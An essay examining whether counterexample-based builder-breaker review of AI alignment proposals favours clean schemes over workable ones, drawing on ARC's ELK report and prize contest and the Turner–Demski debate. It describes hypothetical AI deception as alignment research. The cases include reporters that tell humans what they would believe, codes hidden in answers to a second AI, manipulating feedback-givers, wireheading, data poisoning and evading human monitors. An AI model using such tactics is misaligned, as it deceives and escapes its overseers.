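# Does counterexample review of AI alignment proposals favor clean schemes over workable ones?

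## How builder-breaker review works and what it is accused of

Builder-breaker review is a way of testing proposals for making AI systems safe. A builder proposes a scheme, and a breaker looks for a case where it fails. They repeat this until the breaker can find no failure or the builder can think of no new scheme. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the rules. It is a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that Paul Christiano founded. Critics say the method favors schemes clean enough to reason about on paper over methods that might work well enough in practice. Defenders reply that a harsh filter is right when a single failure could be catastrophic.

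AI alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers intend. An alignment proposal describes how to do this: what data to train on, what behavior to reward, and who checks the results and with what help. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) evaluates each proposal on four criteria. Outer alignment is whether people would like a model that optimized for the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that tries to accomplish that objective. The other two criteria are whether the training process is competitive with other ways of building advanced AI and whether the finished system could do the jobs people want done.

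People usually write alignment proposals for systems more capable than any they can train at the time, so much of the reviewing happens on paper. Christiano and his co-authors worried that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to invent another. Weaker models may not show the problem. Reviewing on paper is also fast, since a team can go through many training strategies in the time it would take to implement one.

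Alignment researchers still use this kind of review. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) lays out a full argument that a system trained through debate between AI models is safe, and concedes in its conclusion that the argument is not strong with current techniques. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "alignment stress tests", in which a team of attackers looks for a situation where an assumption in a scheme's safety argument fails. These tests can include experiments, but they involve the same search for counterexamples as builder-breaker review.

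### The rules

ARC built its version of the game around one problem. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer. A round has five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a hypothetical world in which the strategy might fail. Only the details that bear on the strategy need filling in, such as how the model works internally.
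3. The builder describes what the strategy should produce in that world.
4. The breaker describes something bad that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder may argue that the scenario is implausible. That can mean asking for more detail and finding an inconsistency in it, or arguing that training would reach the good result after all.

If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker needs a new test case, and if the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. One person can play both parts. In *My research methodology*, Christiano had already described his own work as alternating between thinking of a plausible algorithm and thinking of a plausible story about how it fails.

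In general, a counterexample is a real or hypothetical situation in which a proposal meets its own conditions and still gives a bad result. For ELK, the breaker has to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows the answer is wrong. Here "knows" means only that the model's computation contains the relevant fact and uses it to make correct predictions. A thief quickly swapping a diamond for a fake is a fair counterexample, but a thief replacing its carbon atoms one by one over many years is a borderline case and does not count. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that they had no formal definition of knowledge and left the final call to human judgment.

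Proposals can start out vague. The breaker first tries to defeat the whole family of strategies an idea suggests, and if that proves hard, the builder adds detail until the breaker has something specific to attack. Either side must be able to be more precise when asked, much as a mathematician who writes an informal proof should be able to formalize it.

### One round: the SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues work through the example of a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. The building has so many sensors and actuators that no human can operate it well, so an AI system does. The system is built around a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Humans rate the predicted footage, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to them.

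An action sequence can look good on camera because it tampers with the camera, and humans who cannot follow the plan will approve it. But the predictor could hardly have forecast the doctored footage without accounting for the tampering, so the information people need is somewhere in its computation. The proposed remedy is a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor that shares its internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

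The builder's first strategy is to train the reporter on easy questions. A weak AI operates the vault, so humans can follow everything that happens, including any clumsy attempt at tampering, and label the answers confidently. The builder hopes that a reporter that learns to answer truthfully in these cases will also do so in cases nobody can follow. Christiano and his co-authors found this plausible at first, since the predictor already has to model the situation, and the natural way to answer may be to translate that model into human words.

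For the test case, the breaker supposes that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the variables it depends on. Once some values are known, the net gives probabilities for all the others. The predictor takes the footage so far (*v*₁) and the actions (*a*), infers its hidden variables *u* (where things are, what the robber did, the voltage on a wire), and from these predicts the footage that follows (*v*₂). The breaker supposes that humans also use a Bayes net, but a different one, with hidden variables *h* such as "where the diamond is". Humans see *v*₁, *a* and *v*₂, infer *h*, and answer from that.

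The builder hopes for a reporter that maps *u* onto *h*. If the predictor tracks what occupies every point in space and the human thinks in terms of "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag", the reporter looks up which points contain diamond and picks the matching human category. This is the direct translator. The breaker points to another reporter, which ignores *u*, takes *v*₁, *a* and the predicted *v*₂, and works out what a human who saw them would conclude. This is the human simulator. (The terms have stuck: *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still uses both to explain the problem.) Asked whether the diamond is still there, the two answer as follows:

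| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training: robber stopped in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training: diamond gone, obvious tampering | No | No | No |
| Later: diamond gone, tampering no human could spot | No | No | Yes |

The translator and the simulator give identical answers on the training data, so their scores do not favor the honest translator. If a human labeler makes a mistake, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces the mistake. ARC rejected the strategy even without counting labeling errors.

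The breaker showed only that nothing in the strategy prevents the bad outcome, which was enough to send the builder back to step 1. Nobody demonstrated that training would produce the human simulator. Christiano and his co-authors say only that it is not obvious which of the two would result from gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that reduces a model's training error.

The builder next proposed having one human operate the vault, try to fool the others, and supply the labels. A reporter that imitates the observers would then get answers wrong in training. The breaker answered with a reporter that reasons as well as it can within human concepts, and so checks for every software flaw a human operator might think to exploit. This reporter does as well as the direct translator in training, but it misses an attack that relies on facts about transistor physics that no human knows.

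### Why one plausible failure is enough

The verdict follows from the worst-case criterion, under which a proposal fails if any plausible situation defeats it, however unlikely. Christiano and his co-authors anticipated the objection that no real neural network is one tidy Bayes net. They agreed that real models will be messier, but a predictor that reasons with a single Bayes net is logically consistent and physically possible, so the strategy has to handle it. They also expected messy models to do something like Bayes-net inference some of the time, and saw no reason why the rest of what those models do should make honesty easier to train.

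*My research methodology* shows more clearly how little it takes to reject a scheme. In it, Christiano considered a simple scheme of training an AI on human ratings and described how the AI could covertly gather resources and fake its camera footage. He thought this was pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and rejected the scheme because the story was at least plausible. In the comments, he described a failure story as "basically plausible until proven implausible".

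The breaker's story is rejected if it contradicts something known about the world. Christiano withdrew one of his own because it had an AI simulating physics at the lowest level, including the computer it runs on, which is impossible. He then found that a version with a less detailed simulation caused the same difficulty. The ELK report also sets aside silly reporters, such as one that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana", on the grounds that ordinary training methods would weed them out. The builder's solution, in turn, may use only a little more computation than training the same system without safety measures, because developers might otherwise skip it.

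People can design for the worst case without expecting it to happen. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* distinguishes several reasons for assuming the worst case and compares one of them to cryptography. A cryptographer may assume that an eavesdropper reads every message without believing that this is usually true. The assumption is simple, and a method that works under it also works in milder conditions.

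The game can also be played without ARC's criterion for passing a proposal. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* describes a version in which the builder argues only that failure is improbable, and the breaker attacks the assumptions behind that estimate. Some complaints about builder-breaker review are therefore about ARC's criterion, and would not apply if the players chose a different one.

### The charge

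The charge that counterexample review favors clean schemes over workable ones combines at least three claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

The usual accusation is that the builder-breaker game draws researchers' effort toward analyzable schemes and away from messy techniques, because analyzable schemes are the ones they can play it with. An analyzable scheme is a proposal stated precisely enough that a reader can work out on paper how it behaves in a described situation. Training the reporter on easy questions is one example. A messy technique is a method whose success depends on empirical details of training and data, so people have to measure whether it works. A familiar example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model toward outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. The game's advocates do count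 ease of analysis as an advantage. Christiano likes being able to spend time on "simple or extreme toy cases", and a commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* calls the worst-case assumption "often radically easier to think about" than realistic ones.

The worst-case criterion gives no credit for a partial solution, which makes a failure rarer or less severe without ruling it out. A reporter that misses one case of tampering in a million scores the same as one that misses all of them, provided that case is plausible. One objection is that the game therefore discards methods that would have helped. Alex Turner, commenting on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, complained that the game pushes people into "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

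When every algorithm he can think of fails, Christiano tries to combine the failure stories into one about why alignment might be impossible, and he counts this as a second way to win. An impossibility result is an argument or proof that no scheme in a stated class can meet a stated requirement. Critics suspect that counting such results as wins will steer the review toward them, whether or not the original problem was hopeless. Christiano did not expect it to be hopeless, and in the ELK report he gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution exists.

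Testing these claims requires separating what researchers propose, what they submit to review, and what passes. A selection effect, which is a distortion in a record caused by how its items were chosen, can enter at any of these stages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have 50 analyzable ideas and 50 messy ones, and submit 40 of the analyzable ideas and 10 of the messy ones to review. If the breaker defeats nine in ten of each kind, four analyzable schemes and one messy one survive. Most of the survivors are analyzable because researchers submitted more analyzable ideas, not because the breaker favored them.

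A bias at one stage can reverse at the next. If precise schemes are easier to refute, the record of defeats will contain many clean schemes, while vague ones go unrefuted. ARC's demand for more detail whenever the breaker gets stuck reduces this effect, at least for proposals that can be made more detailed.

ARC's own record is lopsided in another way, because no proposal in the report passed. ARC then opened the search to outsiders with a prize contest and evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. A reader who later reviewed ARC's announcement of the report still called ELK an open problem. We could therefore learn very little about what kind of scheme the review favors from counting the proposals that survived.

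ARC was also willing to use some methods that had failed review. In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues say what they would do if they had a powerful AI and almost no time to prepare. They would train many different reporters on data from many sources, with various penalties meant to discourage human simulators, and treat an action as suspect if any reporter flagged tampering. Many of these ingredients had already failed against the breaker earlier in the report. The team thought the combination might plausibly work in straightforward cases but would almost certainly fail for large models that had learned to run their own searches.

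## Why precise proposals collect the counterexamples

A breaker refutes a proposal by working out what it would do in some situation, which is easier when the builder has described the proposal more exactly. Christiano intended this, writing in *My research methodology* that as an algorithm becomes more concrete, it gets "easier and easier to tell a failure story" about it. For the same reason, he and his colleagues ask the builder for more detail. Researchers therefore favor precise proposals when choosing what to review, but also find them easier to refute.

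A commenter on *My research methodology* restated the game in the language of logic. The aim is to find a proposal *x* such that, for every plausible world *y*, *x* is safe in *y*. The search runs like this:

1. Pick a proposal *x* and start an empty list of worlds.
2. Look for a world *y* in which *x* is unsafe. If there is none, *x* is the answer.
3. Otherwise add *y* to the list, find a new *x* that is safe in every world on the list, and go back to step 2.

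Computer scientists use loops like this to generate programs automatically. The loop avoids a search over all proposals and all worlds at once, but every pass requires someone to decide whether *x* is safe in *y*. A person can do that on paper for an analyzable scheme and a simple world. For a messy technique, often nobody knows until somebody trains the model, and the loop has no step for handling an unknown answer.

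A messy proposal can still be precise. A developer can write out the code for RLHF in full and still be unable to derive how the trained model will behave in a new situation, because that depends on what the network learned. ARC's rules let the breaker suppose that the network learned something in particular, as long as the supposition is plausible. Christiano could therefore reject training on human ratings without running anything.

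Another commenter wondered whether this makes refutation too easy, since a breaker can always object that nobody fully controls what patterns of thought a model learns. Christiano replied that he needs a story that ends with something bad happening. He asks what kind of model the training produced, why it did well on the training data, and why it would do harm elsewhere, then checks whether some other model fits the training data even better. He fills in a limited number of details and stops when the story seems plausible enough, a procedure he admitted is not fully precise.

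A breaker can refute messy techniques too, at least under ARC's rules, but the refutation leads to fewer revisions. The builder of a precise scheme can change it to handle the bad case, and the ELK report describes a long series of such changes, each of which met a new counterexample. If the breaker objects to a messy technique because a network might generalize badly, the builder has little to change on paper. Clean schemes therefore keep accumulating counterexamples as they are revised, while a messy technique gets one and drops out of the discussion.

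### Three reasons to work on the worst case

Christiano accepted that the worst case sets a much higher bar, and that clearing it may be impossible. He gave three reasons why it could still be easier than finding a method that works in practice:

- Researchers can iterate faster, because it is often easier to think of one story in which an algorithm fails than to characterize how it behaves in practice.
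- They can spend much of their time on simple or extreme toy cases, since the algorithm has to work there too.
- They can find algorithms with a good chance of working in the future without knowing what AI will look like or how quickly it will advance.

The speed and the toy cases only help with proposals whose behavior someone can work out on paper. A team might have one idea that it can test in an afternoon of argument and another that needs months of training runs. If the team values quick iteration, it will take up the first idea, and it will probably do the same next time, even if nobody on the team believes that clean schemes are safer. Toy cases also favor clean schemes, because a technique that depends on the tendencies of large trained networks has no definite behavior to trace in a world with six variables.

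A technique that is hard to analyze could also avoid relying on forecasts about future models, if experiments showed it working across many kinds of model. Wanting to avoid such forecasts does count against techniques tuned to today's networks, but only because they may stop working later.

One commenter disputed the advantages of both fast iteration and toy cases. The commenter argued that the builder eventually needs a claim about every plausible story, which probably requires understanding how the algorithm behaves after all. The commenter also raised the usual worry that solutions work on toy models and then fail in practice. Christiano answered that researchers can iterate fast until they have an algorithm that is hard to break, and can use toy cases until they have one that handles all of them. He thought both points were a long way off. He called it an open question how close such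 an algorithm would be to one that actually works, though he suspected it would have the right basic shape.

If that is right, the advantage lies mostly in rejecting schemes. Analysis on paper can rule out bad ideas with little effort, provided they are ideas that can be analyzed that way. Christiano still favored doing theoretical and applied work in parallel, and thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected applied work to end up orders of magnitude larger.

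He also had reason to hope that the clean schemes would be the workable ones, because modern machine learning rests largely on simple algorithms that look good on paper and scale well. That is a fair point about where good algorithms come from, but researchers learned which simple algorithms scale by running them.

### Would a messier model be easier to make honest?

That real networks are less tidy than the toy cases is not a valid objection under the worst-case criterion. For people who do not accept that criterion, Christiano also argued that a scheme that fails on simple cognition will probably fail on complex cognition too.

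For example, a scheme that cannot cope with a model that only makes simple logical deductions seems unlikely to cope with one that mixes those deductions with other kinds of reasoning. He added that he had seen no alignment scheme that would "leverage complexity per se in order to work". He thought that larger, messier models are more likely to have some piece with a given desirable property, such as a few neurons that are easy to understand, but less likely to have that property in every piece. Christiano and colleagues tried other simple test cases besides the Bayes net and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

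This argument works well for schemes that need every piece of the model to work as intended, but it is weaker for a safeguard that needs only one. An alarm that goes off when any of many signals looks wrong might do better on a messy model, which has more places for a sign of a problem to appear. ARC's own emergency plan works this way, since any one of many reporters can flag tampering, but it still needs at least one reporter that gives true answers.

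The ELK report also contains a scheme that comes close to what Christiano said he had not seen. The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions, so it would work just as well with a predictor that had quite different internals. The direct translator depends on details of one particular predictor, such as whether its 38th and 187th variables are equal. The builder therefore penalizes reporters that work with many different predictors, as well as penalizing complexity or computing time.

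The breaker responds with a human simulator that has memorized what its own predictor looks like and gives nonsense answers when attached to any other. This avoids the new penalty, but memorizing a predictor takes parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. If the predictor has a long description, the memorizing reporter might need more parameters than the direct translator. So the breaker assumes a predictor with a short description, such as one that simulates a huge number of atoms all obeying the same few laws.

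Here the breaker won by making the predictor unusually clean. Christiano and his co-authors said the approach had significant promise when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, and that this was apparently the typical case. The breaker defeats their penalty on computing time in a similar way. That penalty favors the direct translator if it is hard to work out what a human would conclude, so the breaker supposes that it is easy. Christiano and his co-authors thought this counterexample left much more hope than the earlier ones, because someone might find a dataset that makes the reasoning hard enough. Nobody showed that either penalty works on a messy model. But a scheme that fails on a simple model does not always fail on a complicated one, and of all the report's counterexamples, these two look like the weakest grounds for inferring that it would.

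In a footnote, the team conceded that messiness may change when a method starts to fail. They gave a caricature in which a method works on a tidy predictor until it reaches a billion parameters. On a realistic, messy predictor, the method might work until a trillion, because most of those parameters would not belong to a single model of the world. The delay makes no difference to the search for a worst-case solution, but a factor of a thousand could matter a great deal to someone choosing a method for current systems.

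### The ELK contest

In January and February 2022, ARC paid outsiders to take the role of builder. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win without solving ELK if it specified a training strategy that handled every counterexample so far, so that ARC would need a new one to break it. Such an entry won at least $5,000, and an idea that was new to ARC could win up to $50,000 if it was promising enough or if breaking it took a new idea.

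ARC listed nine features of a hard case. A strategy had to work in a world that had all of them, unless the entrant could show that some were impossible or inconsistent with one another. One feature was that the predictor is very large but has a simpler description than the human's model of the world. The penalty on reporters that work with many predictors failed under this assumption, and an entry could not win by relying on the predictor being complicated.

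ARC also told entrants there was "a tradeoff between specifying your approach precisely, and including your own counterexample". Entrants could submit a broad idea if they included a counterexample to the whole category. If they thought the idea worked, ARC asked them to describe it in enough detail for ARC to see how to implement it, or to include one very specific version.

ARC received 197 proposals. According to ARC's *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. That is about one prize for every six proposals, and nobody won the top amount. Most submissions explored approaches that ARC had already considered. It grouped about 90% of them into families according to the counterexample it used against them, including these:

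| What the builder proposes | ARC's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with what is really happening | The reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a random seed and picks among stories a human would believe |
| Penalize a reporter if another model can use it to predict human beliefs | A human simulator so scrambled that no other model can reuse it |
| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
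| Penalize abrupt changes in the answers when the world changes only a little | The predictor stores facts as sentences, where inserting "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Penalize a reporter for using many parts of the predictor | It can take fewer parts to tell what a human will believe than to tell what is true |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger and stronger predictors, with only a small change each time | A predictor acquires a completely new way of predicting, with no intermediate stage |

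The entries that involved a second AI show how precision affected the outcome. Entrants hoped that truthful answers would be especially useful to the second AI, for example in guessing the predictor's internal state. ARC's first counterexample was a reporter that hides a code for the second AI in the wording of its answers. ARC thought such a channel would almost always exist, and gave only an honorable mention to proposals that this counterexample defeated.

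Other entrants closed the channel by stripping out the wording or allowing only a few answers, and by checking the answers for consistency. To defeat these proposals, ARC had to imagine a reporter that hides its code in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantive further assumption about the world and awarded the proposals prizes. The more carefully specified entries required a more elaborate counterexample and won more money.

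ARC was not certain that all its counterexamples could happen. Some entrants proposed compressing the predictor's state so that a reporter could still answer questions but could not tell what a human would believe. ARC replied that the compressor might work by simulating a human. The most naive way to do this involves listing every possible world, and ARC said it was unclear whether the counterexample was computationally feasible.

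ARC responded differently to more practical suggestions. Some entrants wanted to add sensors or make them harder to tamper with. ARC had counterexamples to some versions of this, but also said it was generally interested in cases where nobody can prevent tampering. The ELK report had already said that more sensors, if they worked, would be "at best an empirical contingency". Other entrants suggested training in realistic simulations where developers know the true answers. ARC's main objection was that building enough simulations would be too hard for the resulting models to compete with ones trained on the real world. Both suggestions are close to what critics mean by messy techniques, and ARC set them aside largely because of the contest's scope and the expected difficulty of building enough simulations.

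The contest is therefore good evidence of a preference for analyzable schemes at the submission stage. Because the rules discouraged people from submitting messy techniques, we can't use the contest to judge how those would have fared against the breaker. ARC also warned that its judging involved many fuzzy calls and slightly inconsistent standards, and that failing to win a prize did not consistently indicate a proposal's value.

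ARC's later work moved further toward mathematics. ARC described formalizing the presumption of independence (roughly, treating quantities as unrelated until there is reason to think otherwise) as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. It also ran a contest on two problems about filling in the missing entries of a matrix, and *Matrix completion prize results* reported useful submissions but no complete solution. Either a pull toward clean problems or a theory group's honest judgment about what ELK requires would lead to work like this, and the contest alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

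### What a refutation count hides

Some invented numbers show how far the ease of finding flaws can distort the record. Suppose researchers submit 20 precise proposals and 20 messy ones, and half of each kind are sound. The breaker finds a flaw in a flawed proposal with probability 0.9 if it is precise and 0.3 if it is messy, and never rejects a sound one. On average, the results are:

| | Precise | Messy |
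|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 20 | 20 |
| Sound | 10 | 10 |
| Broken | 9 | 3 |
| Survivors | 11 | 17 |
| Share of survivors that are sound | 10 of 11 (91%) | 10 of 17 (59%) |

The two groups are equally good, but someone who counts refutations would conclude that precise proposals are three times as likely to be bad. Similarly, ARC's counterexamples in the ELK contest do not show that the 197 entries were worse than ideas nobody had described precisely enough to refute.

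However, surviving review is much stronger evidence that a proposal is sound when the proposal is precise. It raises the chance that a precise proposal is sound from 50% to 91%, but raises the chance for a messy one only to 59%. If a share *s* of proposals is sound and the breaker finds a flaw in an unsound proposal with probability *d*, the share of survivors that are sound is *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)). Even if only one in eight precise proposals were sound initially, the precise survivors would be as trustworthy as the messy ones in the table. It is therefore reasonable to prefer clean schemes that have survived a serious attack, even for someone who thinks most clean schemes are bad.

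This does not justify dropping the messy proposals, which could go through more reviews instead. If each review had an independent 30% chance of finding the flaw, seven reviews would find it about 92% of the time, slightly more often than one review would find the flaw in a precise proposal. But reviewers who all reason on paper would probably miss the same things, so some of the seven reviews would have to be experiments.

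The numbers also depend on the breaker never rejecting a sound proposal. If "sound" means that a proposal would work in practice, ARC's breaker can reject sound proposals, since one plausible story of failure is enough for a rejection. Messy techniques are especially likely to be rejected this way, because it is nearly always plausible that a network will learn the wrong thing.

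## How one counterexample comes to outweigh partial success

The worst-case criterion counts only a proposal's lowest score across all plausible worlds, so a reporter that answers truthfully in 999 situations out of 1,000 gets the same verdict as one that never answers truthfully. Someone interested in typical results would instead average the scores, weighting each world by its probability. The lowest score can never exceed the average, so a proposal that is acceptable in the worst case is also acceptable on average, as a commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* pointed out. But a partial solution may do well on average and still fail badly in some world.

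The worst-case criterion rejects a method that "works 99.9% of the time" in either of two senses. The method may fail on one use in every thousand, which gives developers a steady supply of failures to notice and study. Or there may be one chance in a thousand that the whole method rests on a mistake and fails whenever it matters.

One entrant in the ELK contest, who later reviewed the report, found this strange. The reviewer thought it more natural to rank proposals by how likely they were to reduce the chance of misalignment, since the aim was to lower the risk as far as possible, not to find something that would definitely work. The reviewer asked whether ARC thought in such terms, for instance that a given strategy improves the chance of getting the direct translator by about 2%. The reviewer also asked ARC to discuss medium-difficulty scenarios and to explain what it would do if it expected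 human-level AI in two years and still had no worst-case solution.

The ELK report's emergency plan partly meets the last request. The numbers are harder to supply. In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that the whole project had a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy with no plausible story of how it leads to egregious misalignment. But nobody had data on how often gradient descent finds a direct translator inside a superhuman predictor, so 2% for a single strategy would also have been a guess. Ranking is easier because the judge only has to say which of two strategies is more likely to work. Christiano and colleagues already made rough judgments of this kind when they wrote that some counterexamples left more hope than others.

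### Turner's complaint

Alex Turner and Abram Demski, both alignment researchers, argued about the weight of counterexamples in the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, which Demski posted in September 2022. Turner complained that many rounds of counterexamples push the builder into a contorted corner of the options. In each round, the breaker names a danger that might be real, and the builder treats it as real, drops the proposal and considers only schemes that avoid the danger. Eventually the builder is designing for a world in which every speculation has come true, and Turner thought such a builder could be "totally out-of-touch from the reality of the problem".

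As an invented example, suppose the breaker defeats five schemes in a row, each time with a different danger that has a 30% chance of being real. The builder then drops five schemes that each had a 70% chance of working. If the dangers are independent, the chance that at least one of the five would have worked is 1 − 0.3⁵, or about 99.8%. If the dangers are either all real or all unreal, as they might be when each is a variant of the human simulator, the chance is only 70%. In both cases someone would have to run experiments to find out which schemes work, but in the game as Turner described it, the builder moves on to a sixth, more complicated scheme instead.

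Turner's own example concerned a danger that Demski had used in the post. People who train an agent with feedback hope that it learns what they meant to teach. It might instead learn to model the feedback process in detail and pursue good feedback by any means, such as manipulating the people who give it or seizing control of its own reward signal (wireheading). Demski argued that reward signals cannot rule this out, because an agent that pursues good feedback also does what earns it. He did not claim that agents will behave this way. The human simulator is a counterexample of the same type.

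Turner described a hypothetical case in which a network does not form a motive built around its training process. Developers first train the network to predict data and imitate demonstrations. He conjectured that such a network would represent training processes in general without modeling its own in any detail. The developers then reward it for approaching a diamond and not for approaching other objects. The network's goal depends on which of its existing concepts the first updates attach to. If they attach to its concept of a diamond, it starts to seek diamonds, and this already earns the reward. Later updates then have little to correct, so they never strengthen a motive built around the training process enough for it to form.

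Turner allowed that this argument might fail, but denied that this was a reason to build an extremely complicated scheme that makes modeling the feedback process a losing strategy. He often saw builder-breaker arguments end with the conclusion that basic reinforcement learning obviously won't work. He would have preferred them to end with the question of which training settings lead a network to model its feedback. He also sketched an experiment in which researchers would locate the concepts that drive the decisions of a network trained by imitation, then watch how reinforcement learning connects to them.

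He distinguished this from choosing a scheme for immediate use. If researchers had to propose one tomorrow, they should add up the probabilities as they stand. While they are still assessing an approach and can learn more about it, he thought it premature to drop the approach because of uncertainty that an experiment could reduce. (Demski's answer to the case of tomorrow was to build nothing, if that is an option. Someone with no training in bridge design who has one day to draw up blueprints should probably not deliver any.)

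### Demski's defense of the game

Demski compared the game to searching a tree of possibilities. A counterexample makes one branch look less promising, and a good searcher returns to neglected branches after getting stuck elsewhere. The builder can also answer a counterexample with the kind of argument Turner had given. So perhaps Turner had noticed a human bias toward treating counterexamples as decisive and forgetting to go back. Demski was inclined to see that as a flaw in how he applied the method, and asked why the method itself should be biased.

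Demski used coin flips to illustrate how a builder could reason with probabilities. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins comes up heads, and the breaker objects that they might all come up tails. The right response is to work out how likely that is. With ten coins the chance is 1 in 1,024, which Demski thought might be unacceptably high. With billions of coins it might not be worth worrying about, although the plan could still fail.

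In the post itself, he had added that an improbable counterexample may suggest many others like it, which together are too probable to dismiss. A hundred independent failures, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance, give a 9.5% chance that at least one occurs. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* has a similar example, in which a terrorist joins the team that labels an AI's training data and poisons the data. Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organization Redwood Research, who wrote that post, thought this was not very likely, but that there were probably 100 scenarios just as plausible. A reviewer who uses probabilities can therefore still reject a plan over one unlikely counterexample, provided the breaker could produce the many others like it.

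Demski eventually suggested that Turner's whole point might be that the game focuses on constructing arguments when experiments could settle some of the uncertainty. He said that if the breaker finds a testable assumption, the builder can test it next.

Turner agreed that this had been most of his point. He wrote out a short imaginary game to see how Demski's version would go. The breaker warns that the agent might wirehead, and the builder replies that the risk seems fairly low and gives reasons. The breaker then asks which kind of training algorithm the builder has in mind and raises a more specific worry about it. Turner thought a game like that would be productive. He conceded that he had not separated the ideal process from how people usually practice it, and that he should have criticized the practice. He based even that criticism on "my own historical experience with the process as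 I imperfectly recall it".

Turner's complaint is weak evidence of how often researchers overweight counterexamples, because it rests on one participant's memory. Demski's defense applies to the version of the game in his post, where the builder may argue that a failure is improbable, but not to ARC's version. There, the builder can answer a counterexample by showing that it is implausible, but not by showing that it is plausible but rare. A researcher who follows ARC's rules correctly will drop a scheme that works 99.9% of the time, so here the extra weight on counterexamples comes from the rules themselves.

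Running a test would not always help the builder in ARC's version either, because a successful experiment shows only what today's networks learned. The breaker can accept the result and still describe a future network that learns something else.

### What they still disagreed about

Demski admitted to a bias against experiments of this kind because he did not see how to generalize with high confidence from today's observations to highly capable future systems. He found Turner's conjecture about the diamond agent reasonable for smaller networks. But in a large enough network, he argued, some randomly formed subnetwork will already embody the unwanted motive and another the wanted one, so training has to push specifically toward the wanted motive and away from the other. He suspected that many of Turner's beliefs fit a view of humans, current machine learning systems and future AI as one fairly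 uniform continuum, which he was unwilling to assume. He compared the difficulty to finding out what lies over the next hill "by only checking things on this side of the hill".

Turner expected the argument about subnetworks to fail, though he said he did not know enough machine learning theory to be very confident. Each update changes the network in the direction that improves its score fastest, and he expected most of that change to favor simple motives that involve no model of the training process. He thought early learning would build on low-level features, like the edge detectors in a vision network, and that these would shape later learning. The agent might eventually model its training process and perhaps deceive its developers, but it would not start out that way. He also objected that the argument proves too much, because one can imagine a subnetwork that games the score under any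 training objective, even a perfect one.

Demski thought the dispute depended on simplicity. He would regard the problem of deceptive agents as basically solved if someone had a measure of simplicity that reliably screened out networks that model their own training. He doubted that the obvious candidates would work, because the shortest program that fits a lot of data about our universe may well contain a model of our universe, and a small circuit that performs complex tasks still has to model the world in some depth. He knew of nobody who had made the argument successfully, though he did not think the direction was obviously wrong. He guessed that shaping networks properly would require training objectives that depend on the network's internals as well as its outputs.

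They also disagreed about partial success in a more literal sense. Turner thought it might be fine if training gave the agent both a desire for diamonds and a desire for reward, because an agent can value several things. Demski replied that this depends on how the agent combines them, and gave an example with two options and two hypotheses about what is valuable:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
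| Value under hypothesis A | 1 | 2 |
| Value under hypothesis B | 2 | 1 |

Suppose the agent gives hypothesis A a probability of 51% and B 49%. Option 1 is worth 1 under A and 2 under B, and option 2 is worth 2 under A and 1 under B. An agent that maximizes expected value rates option 1 at 0.51 × 1 + 0.49 × 2 = 1.49 and option 2 at 1.51, so it always picks option 2, never the one B favors. An agent that bargains between the hypotheses flips a fair coin to choose an option. If A stands for reward and B for diamonds, training that almost succeeded in making the agent care about diamonds achieves nothing in the first agent, but the second still picks the option that is better for diamonds half the time.

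Turner expected trained networks to behave more like the bargaining agent. In his account, training produces many separate influences on decisions, and the network tends to choose plans that several of them favor. Many of them would count against a plan that let a single influence control the network's decisions. Demski did not accept that deep reinforcement learning produces this by default.

Neither Turner nor Demski reported any measurements. A relevant experiment would train networks of several sizes and check which motive forms in each. Finding the same result at every size would count in Turner's favor, but it would not satisfy Demski, who worries about a change that appears only in networks larger than any yet tested. A commenter on *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* was closer to Turner, expecting many assumptions grounded in experiments to "generalize quite far, all the way to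 AGI", meaning AI with general, human-level abilities. That is also a forecast, and people who disagree about it will disagree about how much a successful experiment should offset a counterexample.

### Whether anything is looking for the flaw

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris asks how the bad case would come about. Sometimes something is optimizing against the developers. If ten smart people check a misaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden tricks, the AI will probably find a trick they miss, even if only a tiny share of its possible actions contain one. In other situations, a process with no tendency to pick bad items chooses from a set that includes some, so it matters how common they are.

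Shlegeris thought alignment researchers often confuse these situations, and he wrote the post after catching himself doing so. A misaligned AI will look for a way through its safeguards, so blocking only some of its strategies achieves little. But the training process, he wrote, "isn't trying to kill you". If half the models that training might produce are aligned, the developers have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. A rare misaligned model can do harm only if training actually produces it.

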